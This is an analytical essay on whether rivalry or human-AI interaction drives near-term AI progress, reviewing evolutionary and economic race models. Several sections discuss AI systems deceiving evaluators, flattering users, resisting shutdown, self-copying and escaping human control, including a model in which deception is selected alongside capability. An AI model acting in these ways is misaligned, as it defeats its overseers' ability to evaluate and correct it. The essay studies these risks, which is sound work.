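# What Drives AI Capability Development in the Near Term: Commercial and Military Competition or Human-AI Interaction

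## What the question asks and how the accounts differ

AI capability development means making artificial intelligence systems able to do more. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the leading-edge work. They are usually called frontier laboratories, which are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Governments fund some of the work, buy some of the resulting systems and worry about who else has them. Hundreds of millions of people use the companies' products.

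Two accounts differ on what will determine how fast AI systems improve over the next few years, and at which tasks. In the competition account, the main cause is rivalry between companies or between states and their militaries. In the interaction account, the main cause is people dealing directly with AI systems by using them, rating them or, inside the laboratories, choosing which ones to develop further. The accounts overlap because companies compete for users, and much of the disagreement is about definitions.

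Capability is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or completed tasks. The rate of development is how fast capability grows. Its direction is the set of abilities and dispositions that developers end up building. For example, a model can get better at chemistry or at small talk, and it can become more candid or more flattering. Rate and direction may have different causes. Competition could determine how fast capability grows, for instance, while users shape models' dispositions. Even dispositions may have more than one source. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists undesirable dispositions from competition and those from human data as separate problems.

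The near term runs from late 2026 to about the end of 2029, a period so short that a chip factory started today might barely be producing by the end of it.

### How models learn and how researchers measure them

Developers build a language model in stages, and the two accounts apply to those stages differently. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next fragment well. People wrote most of that text without using an AI system. Pretraining takes money and computing power, but a laboratory can do it without any customers.

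Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, some procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The source of the score matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. With a verifiable reward, a program computes the score by checking the answer, such as whether a proof holds or software passes its tests, so the score doesn't depend on whether people like the answer.

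Two measures of the rate of progress come up repeatedly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can rank two models that never took the same test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes.

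Both yardsticks are about rate. Neither registers whether a model flatters its users, so evidence about direction has to come from elsewhere.

### The two accounts at full strength

A laboratory's managers may want to slow down but keep going because a rival could take their customers, investors and best engineers. The rival's managers reason the same way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that the industry itself raises this objection to restraint, arguing that a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. On this view, competition sets the pace of development, rather than any single participant's choice.

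The same reasoning applies to states. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) sketches a model of two adversaries in which each country's power depends on its total computing capability, and each responds to gaps by adding capacity after a delay. Company rivalry and state rivalry also affect each other, and a commercial product can intensify military rivalry without any government ordering it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, yet Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

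The interaction account starts from the fact that people decide which AI models to train and release. GPT-5 exists because people chose to train it, tested it and released it, not because GPT-4 produced it, and they could have chosen otherwise. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich) calls this domestication and compares it to dog breeding. It argues that because people control which AI systems are copied and developed further, the results follow people's wishes. The paper responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which Hendrycks (2023) expects competition among corporations and militaries to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems. Both papers deal mostly with which traits AI systems will develop, and much less with how fast their capabilities will grow.

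Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. As Boudry and Friederich point out, an army that selects the most lethal system is also breeding AI. This makes the interaction account very broad. Because it covers soldiers, shoppers and software engineers alike, it risks being true whatever happens.

### What "mainly" means

There is no clear way to divide responsibility for AI development into shares, such as 60 percent for rivalry and 40 percent for users. Such a division is possible in some other cases. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Physical laws let us calculate the size of each force separately, so we can say which did more. Nobody has laws of that kind for AI development, and its causes do not simply add up. Computing power, for example, produces nothing without engineers, who produce little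 without it.

Philosophers have proposed many measures of how much one cause contributed compared with another, and the measures disagree. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, use the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, whereas a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. By that standard, oxygen mattered more. But oxygen is always present in forests and fires are rare, so lightning mattered much more if the standard is how close each cause comes to being enough for a fire. Baron and colleagues conclude that causation itself need not come in degrees. One can ask only how much of the effect each cause produced, for example how much pollution each factory put in a lake.

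A driver of AI development is a factor whose removal would noticeably change the rate or direction of development within the period. The main driver is the one whose removal, with the other factors held fixed, would most change what AI systems are like at the end of 2029. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who described a cause as "something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

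On Lewis's standard reading, the test holds the past fixed up to the moment a factor is removed. If rivalry ended in late 2026, the data centres, trained models and know-how would all remain, including any that exist because of rivalry. A factor that mattered enormously in 2023 could therefore matter much less now.

To test whether a factor such as rivalry drives progress, one must also imagine removing all of it, rather than a single laboratory. The encyclopedia describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator; one fires, and the other, seeing this, holds back. If the first had not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would still have died. Laboratories may be similar. If one of them closed tomorrow and the others took over its customers and staff, progress might hardly change, but that would not show that rivalry did not matter.

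A harder problem is that the answer can depend on the order in which forces are removed. In Gan's model, three laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the catastrophe risk its speed creates. In the main scenario, removing the competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The average over both orders is 65 percent, which implies that removing the competition second closes roughly 40 percent or less. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger weighs every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning, three times as heavily.

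Gan uses these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of real laboratories. The difficulty they illustrate is real, though, and is a reason to distrust any precise split between rivalry and users. Large differences between the two are still worth looking for, but it is probably not worth trying to assign percentages.

### Three ways people act on AI systems

"Human-AI interaction" lumps together at least three channels of influence.

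Users act as buyers. They subscribe, cancel, and switch from one product to another, and the money follows them.

Developers can also use people's ratings, edits, accepted suggestions and continued use in the next round of training. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) describe a loop in which people's choices become data, the data train a model, and the model influences what people choose next. Their examples are mostly recommender systems, which suggest videos or products, and even there they found no public information on how often platforms retrain on users' choices. Researchers outside the labs that build chatbots will probably have the same difficulty studying them.

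And developers test and select. Staff try out candidate models, keep some and discard others, long before any customer sees them.

The buyer channel works through market competition, because a customer who drops one chatbot for another both expresses a preference and moves revenue to a rival. Both sides of the evolutionary debate rely on this mechanism. Hendrycks writes that products with more demand spread further and faster, and Boudry and Friederich write that consumer preferences are the predominant selective pressure in a market. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent named competitive dynamics as a major factor when considering a chatbot that says whatever keeps the user talking. Someone else could correctly call the same chatbot a product of user preference. Evidence that companies build what customers pay for therefore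 doesn't favour either account.

The training signal from users sets the interaction account apart. A laboratory could learn from people using its system even if it had no rivals and no revenue.

The developer channel has the opposite weakness, because it passes the removal test too easily. Development would stop if everyone who trains and selects models were removed, but that alone does not make this channel the largest driver. Developers chose among models in both slow and fast years, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. A fairer test would change the channel without removing it, by replacing the staff's judgement with automatic tests or giving the same staff different tastes, and then check whether the next models come out differently.

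### Rivalry without users, and users without rivals

Both accounts include the buyer channel, so it is more useful to distinguish the rivalry effect from the demand effect. The rivalry effect is the change in a developer's behaviour caused by the prospect of being overtaken. The demand effect is the change caused by what users want, and it would also affect a developer without rivals. There are four kinds of laboratory, depending on whether each effect is present.

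| | No serious rivals | Serious rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Many users** | A monopolist: demand effect only | A commercial laboratory in a contested market: both effects at once |
| **No users** | An isolated research group: neither effect | A state laboratory in an arms race: rivalry effect only |

A monopolist would still have reasons to improve its models, since it could charge more for a better one and win over people who do not yet use AI. A state laboratory racing a foreign one might advance quickly with no public users at all, as the Manhattan Project did. But the companies at the frontier all have both many users and serious rivals, so their general record cannot separate the effects of the two. Events that sharply change one but not the other can help, such as a rival releasing a stronger model while customers want roughly what they wanted the day before.

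Competition need not speed up AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that competition accelerates innovation in classic models of patent races, while other work in economics finds that it encourages innovation up to a point and discourages it beyond that. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economic model of AI developers and their energy supply, shows one way this discouragement can arise. With two developers in the market, each one's revenue can rise more slowly as its capability grows, so a further improvement earns less. For the competition account to hold, developers' fear of being overtaken must outweigh this smaller reward.

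Demand from users can also both help and hinder capability research. Gan's model divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and chips used for one are unavailable for the others. A laboratory that lost its users would have more chips for research next month but less money to buy chips next year. Over three years the lost revenue would probably matter more, though a rich enough backer could cover it.

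### Technical push

A comparison of only competition and human-AI interaction will always favor one of them, even if neither accounts for most of the progress. The comparison should therefore include a third possible driver, technical push, which is the improvement that comes from cheaper computing and from AI that does AI research. Either of these could raise capability at a laboratory with a steady budget, whatever its reasons for developing AI.

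Technical push sounds like technological determinism, which has a bad reputation among historians. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, which admits feedback from society but still gives technical momentum the larger role. Jedlička rejects both as guides to the future of AI and borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. That seems right over decades, but technical push requires only that computing keeps getting cheaper and research tools keep improving for about three years, and that laboratories already developing AI continue to do so.

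In Gan's model, the computing power available to a laboratory doubles every six months whatever the laboratory decides. If the laboratory halves the share it devotes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, the model's final milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The length of the delay depends on the assumed growth rate and returns to research. But the example shows how an observer could overestimate a rival's influence. If a laboratory doubles its research effort after a rival's release and then produces a much better model, the observer might credit the rival for an improvement that would mostly have happened anyway.

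Push depends partly on the other two candidates, because somebody has to buy the chips. The cleanest rule is to count a fall in the price of computing as push, and to attribute a bigger budget to whatever led people to approve it, whether that was a competitor, military demand or demand from paying customers.

### What each account predicts

The three candidates lead to different expectations about events that do happen, or could.

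| If... | Competition account | Interaction account | Technical push |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rival releases a stronger model | The laboratory shifts staff and chips into catching up, and new capability arrives sooner | Little change unless users leave; then work turns towards whatever they left for | Release dates may move; capability barely does |
| a laboratory loses its user data | Little change while rivals remain | Progress slows, and models drift from what people find useful | Little change; automatically checked tasks fill the gap |
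| a laboratory loses its military contracts | State rivalry: slower progress, or a turn away from military abilities. Company rivalry: little change | Little change, apart from abilities that military users had asked for | Little change |
| a laboratory has few users | It can still reach the frontier, given strong rivals and a backer | It falls behind, most of all in everyday usefulness | It reaches the frontier if it has enough computing power |
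| few customers pay for an ability | The ability grows if companies or militaries keep score by it | It lags behind abilities that users buy and rate, unless developers prize it themselves | It grows where programs can check answers, or where general training carries over |

Losing user data has to mean that a company loses the data but keeps its customers, as when a contract forbids it to train on its clients' conversations. If the customers left too, the company would also lose revenue, and the comparison would mix the effect of losing data with the effect of losing money.

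Release dates should be interpreted with similar caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of rival AI developers, assumes that capability inside a company becomes visible and earns profit only after a lag. If a laboratory launches a model the week after a competitor does, it had almost certainly finished building that model already. The competitor changed the launch date, but it is harder to tell from outside whether it also changed how soon the capability was developed.

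Progress in computer programming, the ability people cite most often, cannot by itself decide between the accounts. Businesses pay well for coding ability, so laboratories compete to improve it. Programmers accept, edit and reject suggestions all day, which produces a lot of user feedback. Computers can also test code automatically. All three accounts therefore predict rapid progress in coding, and such progress supports them equally. METR's time horizon has some of the same problem, because its tasks are weighted heavily towards software.

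Better evidence comes from abilities that have some of these properties but not others. A computer can check a formal proof in research mathematics, but few customers want one. Many people want a chatbot that is good company and readily rate the ones they use, although no program can verify that quality. If mathematical ability improves as fast as coding ability, paying users and their feedback are unlikely to set the rate of progress. The cause would instead be technical push, competition between laboratories for prestige, or developers' own interest in mathematics.

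## The evolutionary argument: rivalry between developers or selection by people

The competition and interaction accounts conflict most directly over how AI evolves. Both sides agree that new AI models descend from earlier ones and that some designs spread while others disappear through a form of selection. They disagree about what drives this selection and whether it will produce systems that serve people or systems that act to preserve and spread themselves.

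### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as a technical term for agents that behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat the ant, is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks also applies the term to many AI systems that take over a person's job, so some of the behavior he calls selfish is what customers pay for.

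To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (heredity, which he calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users adapt models to their different purposes, so there will be many different agents. Developers copy and modify existing models, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, datasets and training environments. Finally, suppliers keep improving products that sell, and competitors imitate them. In his example, users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft turned to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

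He also relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. If copies exactly resemble their originals, it reduces to:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all chatbots flatter their users (z = 1) and the rest do not (z = 0), and that each flatterer leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the share of flatterers rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. The result is the same whether customers, generals or the programs themselves make the copies.

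According to the evolutionary argument, rivalry affects which agents will spread. Companies and governments adopt the most effective agents they can find to beat their rivals, and they drop human checks that slow the work down. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better. Agents that are harder to switch off will last longer. An agent that only seems useful may spread just as well as a useful one.

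Hendrycks thinks competition has already begun to erode safety. He contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and whose rules engineers could inspect, with today's language models, whose abilities often surprise their makers. But this change is weak evidence that rivalry erodes safety, because deep learning worked much better than hand-written rules, so even a laboratory with no rivals would have had reason to adopt it.

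### Control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Their objection is that dog breeding meets them too.

They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design produce small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Some populations are textbook cases of natural selection and others are marginal. AI looks marginal in several ways. Laboratories borrow from one another, so lines of descent merge instead of just branching. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps.

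Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension of selection is whether intelligent agents direct it. When they do, selection favours the traits they want, whereas blind selection favours whatever survives and reproduces. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Dog breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the dogs became less selfish. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that he uses a broad definition of selection, covering both kinds, to show that it will occur, then a narrow one, covering only blind selection, to predict its results.

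That criticism of his general premise is fair, but it weakens his specific examples less, because people can deliberately choose an agent that only seems useful and so help it spread.

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. An AI system would "go feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision. A third possibility is an AI that plans its own successors. Boudry and Friederich say this wouldn't be blind selection, because the AI would use foresight, but humans would no longer be in control.

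They also consider whether a capable system might notice that people weed out selfish systems, and hide its selfishness. This explanation seems circular to them, since a system must already be selfish before it can hide it. For evolution to explain the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its developers noticing and responding.

### Aviation and nuclear power

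Competition can also make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competing suppliers to cut corners.

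These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, but they may not apply to AI. Airline passengers have a strong reason to prefer safe airlines because they die when planes crash, whereas a company that buys a fast, lightly supervised AI agent may bear only a small part of any harm it causes. In nuclear power, regulation probably mattered more than consumer choice, since households rarely know which reactor produced their electricity. Boudry and Friederich limit their claim to markets where consumer preferences, regulation or liability law favour safety.

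They also concede that regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, while general AI has too many uses for a complete list, and that engineers understand reactors much better than the inside of a large model. They answer the concern about lack of understanding by noting that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes, though they admit that potato breeders often ended up with poisonous plants. They also expect that AI systems which reproduced on their own and competed for many generations would become the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes.

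### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this distinction is close to the one he and Friederich had drawn.

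The standard digital example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes how parasites that exploited other programs' copying code evolved in Tierra without any human selecting for them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry about people breeding AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have selected animals for traits that don't affect human control of their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them harder to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. The three researchers therefore expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems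 more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

They add that imperfect control selects for AI systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised and complete.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far surpass grandmasters but are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at finding security holes helps a program escape, while skill at chess does not. Still, Boudry is right that an ability to escape is different from a tendency to try, and the cattle argument by itself establishes only the ability.

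The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many different people still resembles domestication. Anyone can download and modify an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters are public. Müller and his co-authors think the resulting mix of users, hobbyists and competitors is more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company might select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, attackers for offensive ability and markets for early release over safety. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and that varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He treats a harmful but engaging chatbot much like a cigarette, which tobacco companies deliberately made addictive. His use of "domestication" is consistent, but it means that human breeding offers little assurance that a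 product is good for people.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it domesticated because people chose the tests. His criterion is broad enough to include this system, even though no customer or rater judges the individual agents. Directed selection can therefore happen with very little human-AI interaction, and progress from this source would count mostly as technical push.

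### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry then published a shorter version of his criticism in *PNAS*, arguing that the three researchers had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first appealed to the precautionary principle. They wrote that if informed experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

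More specifically, Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, because they cannot understand the internal workings well enough, and that behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say that they could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

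In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution also has downsides. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although by his account it prevented more clots than it caused. He grants that judging systems only by their behaviour carries some risk, but notes that animal breeders always worked that way.

He argues that the word "deception" implies an interest in the outcome. A moth's misleading wing pattern affects how many copies of its genes survive. A language model already in use has no comparable stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

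That may be true of a single deployed model, but selection also happens earlier. If a model gets higher scores by misleading its evaluators, the developer is more likely to release it and reuse the methods that produced it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a simple model of this process. Each AI has a level of real capability and a separate strategy for deceiving evaluators. Its fitness is the sum of their contributions, and the two evolve independently, so selection increases both. In an invented example, a system with 4 points from capability and 3 from deception beats one with 6 from capability and none from deception.

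Deception may not always give AI systems an advantage, since laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving people. But this retraining targets only the deception that laboratories detect. Objective tests could remove the pressure to deceive human judges, though AI systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. Selection by human judgement can therefore domesticate AI, but it can also favour systems that exploit that judgement.

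### Selection for pleasing users

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argues that current AI lacks the basic drive behind selfishness. Organisms must constantly maintain and repair themselves, and evolution has given them preferences that help them do it. But a language model produces answers for people, and data-centre staff keep it running. Since users' demands are the selection pressure on AI, Heylighen expects AI to become useful, submissive and inclined to flatter. He warns that such systems can reinforce unhealthy or delusional beliefs.

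AI models do flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this reason. Heylighen and Hendrycks both expected flattery, so it does not favour Heylighen's argument over Hendrycks's. Hendrycks reasoned that if people reward answers they believe are right, they will sometimes reward a model for repeating their mistakes.

Flattery also falls between blind and directed selection. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like, without planning the result. Users do something similar when they give high ratings to agreeable answers. They choose each rating deliberately, but hardly anyone intended the ratings to produce a model that flatters.

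### Consumer choice as competition and interaction

Selection by consumers is both competition and interaction. Consumers' preferences determine which traits help a product spread, while rivalry affects how much a company loses when its product is slightly worse than another. In the Price equation, preferences mostly set the sign of the covariance, and rivalry can increase its size.

Imagining a developer without rivals shows which effects depend on rivalry. A monopolist could still test several versions of a chatbot and keep the one that users rated highest. If users liked flattery, the monopolist would have a reason to supply it, so flattery is largely an effect of user demand. Rivalry can lead a company to release a model before safety testing is complete, for fear that another company will launch first. A monopolist might also rush a release, but for other reasons, such as pressure from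 investors.

Hendrycks gives rivalry a larger role. In his optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, a single trustworthy company dominates the AI market and its researchers' intentions determine what most advanced AI is like. In his less optimistic story, there are many companies, and competition overrides their intentions. The outcomes differ because the monopolist has good intentions as well as no rivals. A monopolist that earned money from users' attention might select for much the same chatbot as a competitive market would.

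So the two sides of the evolutionary dispute do not correspond exactly to the competition and interaction accounts. Boudry and Friederich agree that economic and national competition drives the development of many technologies, including AI. Even if they are right that selection is directed, rivalry could still be the main driver. For example, an army that breeds lethal systems because it fears a foreign army is directing selection in response to rivalry.

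### Rate and direction

Most of these arguments are about the direction of development. Hendrycks comes closest to a claim about its rate when he cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, which he summarises as meaning that adaptation is faster when there is more variation. More laboratories trying different designs might then mean faster progress. But the theorem is about fitness, which in his argument means how widely a system spreads. In the chatbot example, average fitness rises from 2 copies to 2.5 as flatterers take over, although no chatbot has learned to do anything new. Copying between laboratories also spreads good ideas quickly but leaves fewer different designs to choose from.

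Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolution to increase AI capability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think evolving AI could overcome obstacles that current learning systems struggle with. It could pass on improvements acquired during use and design useful changes instead of waiting for random ones. Any resulting change in the rate of progress would come from a better search method, which a monopolist could use just as well as a company with rivals.

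Heylighen gives a reason to doubt that user feedback sets the rate of capability development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes how a model responds, but teaching a model most of its knowledge this way would be far too inefficient, because people would have to judge too many answers. Models get most of that knowledge in pretraining. If this is right, current users influence how a model responds much more than what it knows. The argument does not establish how much users contribute to later training in skills such as coding.

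Nuclear power may be a case where selection slowed a technology down. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think strict safety rules held back the industry's growth. If the analysts are right, regulators, rather than customers or rivals, affected how fast the industry grew.

Boudry thinks blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for dominance, and in his later essay he writes of millions of rounds. A laboratory that released a new model every two or three months would produce fewer than twenty generations by the end of 2029. Automated systems that modify and copy agents could produce generations much faster, and Hendrycks imagines thousands of modifications an hour. Hendrycks's near-term forecast therefore depends much more on such systems than on competition between successive commercial models.

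### How to tell directed from blind selection

According to Schmidgall, whoever runs the simulation has to design the selection process unless the programs reproduce themselves. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that conventional evolutionary algorithms have centrally timed generations and a constant population size. A population of self-replicating programs grows and shrinks with births and deaths, and can die out.

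Evidence of blind selection for AI in the outside world would therefore include copies running on computers nobody had assigned to them, in numbers nobody had set. Those copies would also need to differ in heritable ways that affected their survival. The self-replication experiments show only that some systems can copy themselves. A reader of Boudry's essay objected by citing the agents that escaped in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but escape is not enough either, because an agent can break out of its limits without leaving descendants.

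Inside laboratories, the response to countermeasures would be more informative. If developers select against deception and control the trait, it should decline both in the tests used for selection and in different tests that they hold back. If it declines only in the selection tests, they have probably selected for passing those tests. That result would show that the developers were not getting what they intended to select for, though it would not prove that selection was blind.

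Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls. The criteria would have to cover the whole system around a model, including any software that lets it make and run copies. The same model could be used in a cautious chatbot and a self-copying agent, but only the agent could take part in an ecosystem.

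## Economic models of a development race, and a laboratory test

The evolutionary arguments are mostly about which traits AI systems will have. Economists have studied more directly how rivalry affects the speed of invention, first in work on patents and more recently in work on AI.

### Patent races

In a model that Glenn Loury published in 1979, several companies race to make a discovery. The first to succeed gets the patent, and the others get nothing. Each company decides at the start how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of succeeding in any given month. On average, the discovery comes sooner when more companies compete.

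Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance of success every month. One company would need 50 months on average, and three working independently would need about 17. But a monopolist that paid for three independent teams would also need about 17 months, so this speed-up does not come from rivalry.

Rivalry can also raise or lower how much each company spends, depending on when it pays. In Loury's model, companies commit the money at the start, and each commits less when more rivals enter because its own chance of winning falls. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 variation, companies pay as they go until one wins, and each spends more when rivals enter. AI laboratories do some of both, since they sign long contracts for data centres but can move staff and chips between projects fairly quickly.

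Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) studied longer races in which companies can see who is ahead. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are nearly level. A company far behind saves its money because it has little chance of winning, an effect that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* calls the discouragement of laggards. If the model is right, rivalry speeds up AI development most when the leading laboratories are close together.

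In all these models, whoever finishes first gets a large reward. AI laboratories have less reason to hurry than the competitors in these models, because a laboratory that finishes second can still sell its AI system.

### Why more competition can slow innovation

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that competition encourages some companies to innovate and discourages others. In their theory, the effect depends on how much more a company would earn after innovating than before.

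Suppose two companies are level and earn 10 each, and either would earn 20 if it pulled ahead. The gain from innovating is 10. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level companies to 2, while a clear leader still earns 20, the gain rises to 18, so both companies have more reason to innovate. But a third company that is behind and earns nothing has less reason to innovate, because the gain from catching up falls from 10 to 2.

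Aghion and his colleagues looked for this pattern in data on British companies. Innovation, measured by patents, was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower where competition was weaker or stronger, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, so the result doesn't show how many rivals would lead to the most innovation.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a price war would push the leading laboratories to pull ahead and give a trailing laboratory less reason to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on how many laboratories are near the front. The competition account holds only if the first effect is larger, and neither the theory nor the British data can show whether it is in an industry with a handful of companies.

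### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which teams can finish sooner by neglecting safety. Each team has a given amount of skill and decides how much of it to devote to precautions. The team with the most skill left over builds the first transformative AI, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. For example, a team with 5 points of skill that uses 2 on precautions loses to a team with 4 points that uses none.

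In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds if a rival wins. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's skill, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, a team's skill doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, so the model can't show that rivalry makes anyone better at building AI. Rivalry changes the direction of development by making the winning system less safe, and it speeds up progress by at most the time saved by skipping precautions.

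### How fast three laboratories race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, laboratories race for a prize and all share a danger. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. That period might not begin before the end of 2029, so the model may apply to the last part of the near term or to none of it.

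A laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Progress depends on the computing power used for capability research and on how much existing models help with it. Quadrupling that computing power only doubles the pace. The help from AI grows over the period, so by the end the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

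With these assumptions, a laboratory that puts x percent of its computing power into capability research finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The 18 is the number of months the period takes at 50 percent. The 12 is the number of months research capacity takes to double. Total computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity grows more slowly because the returns to computing power are weak.

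If the laboratory halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.414 and the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. This equals 2 to the power of 1.842, so the period lasts 1.842 years, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays the laboratory by only about four months because it reaches the later stages with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

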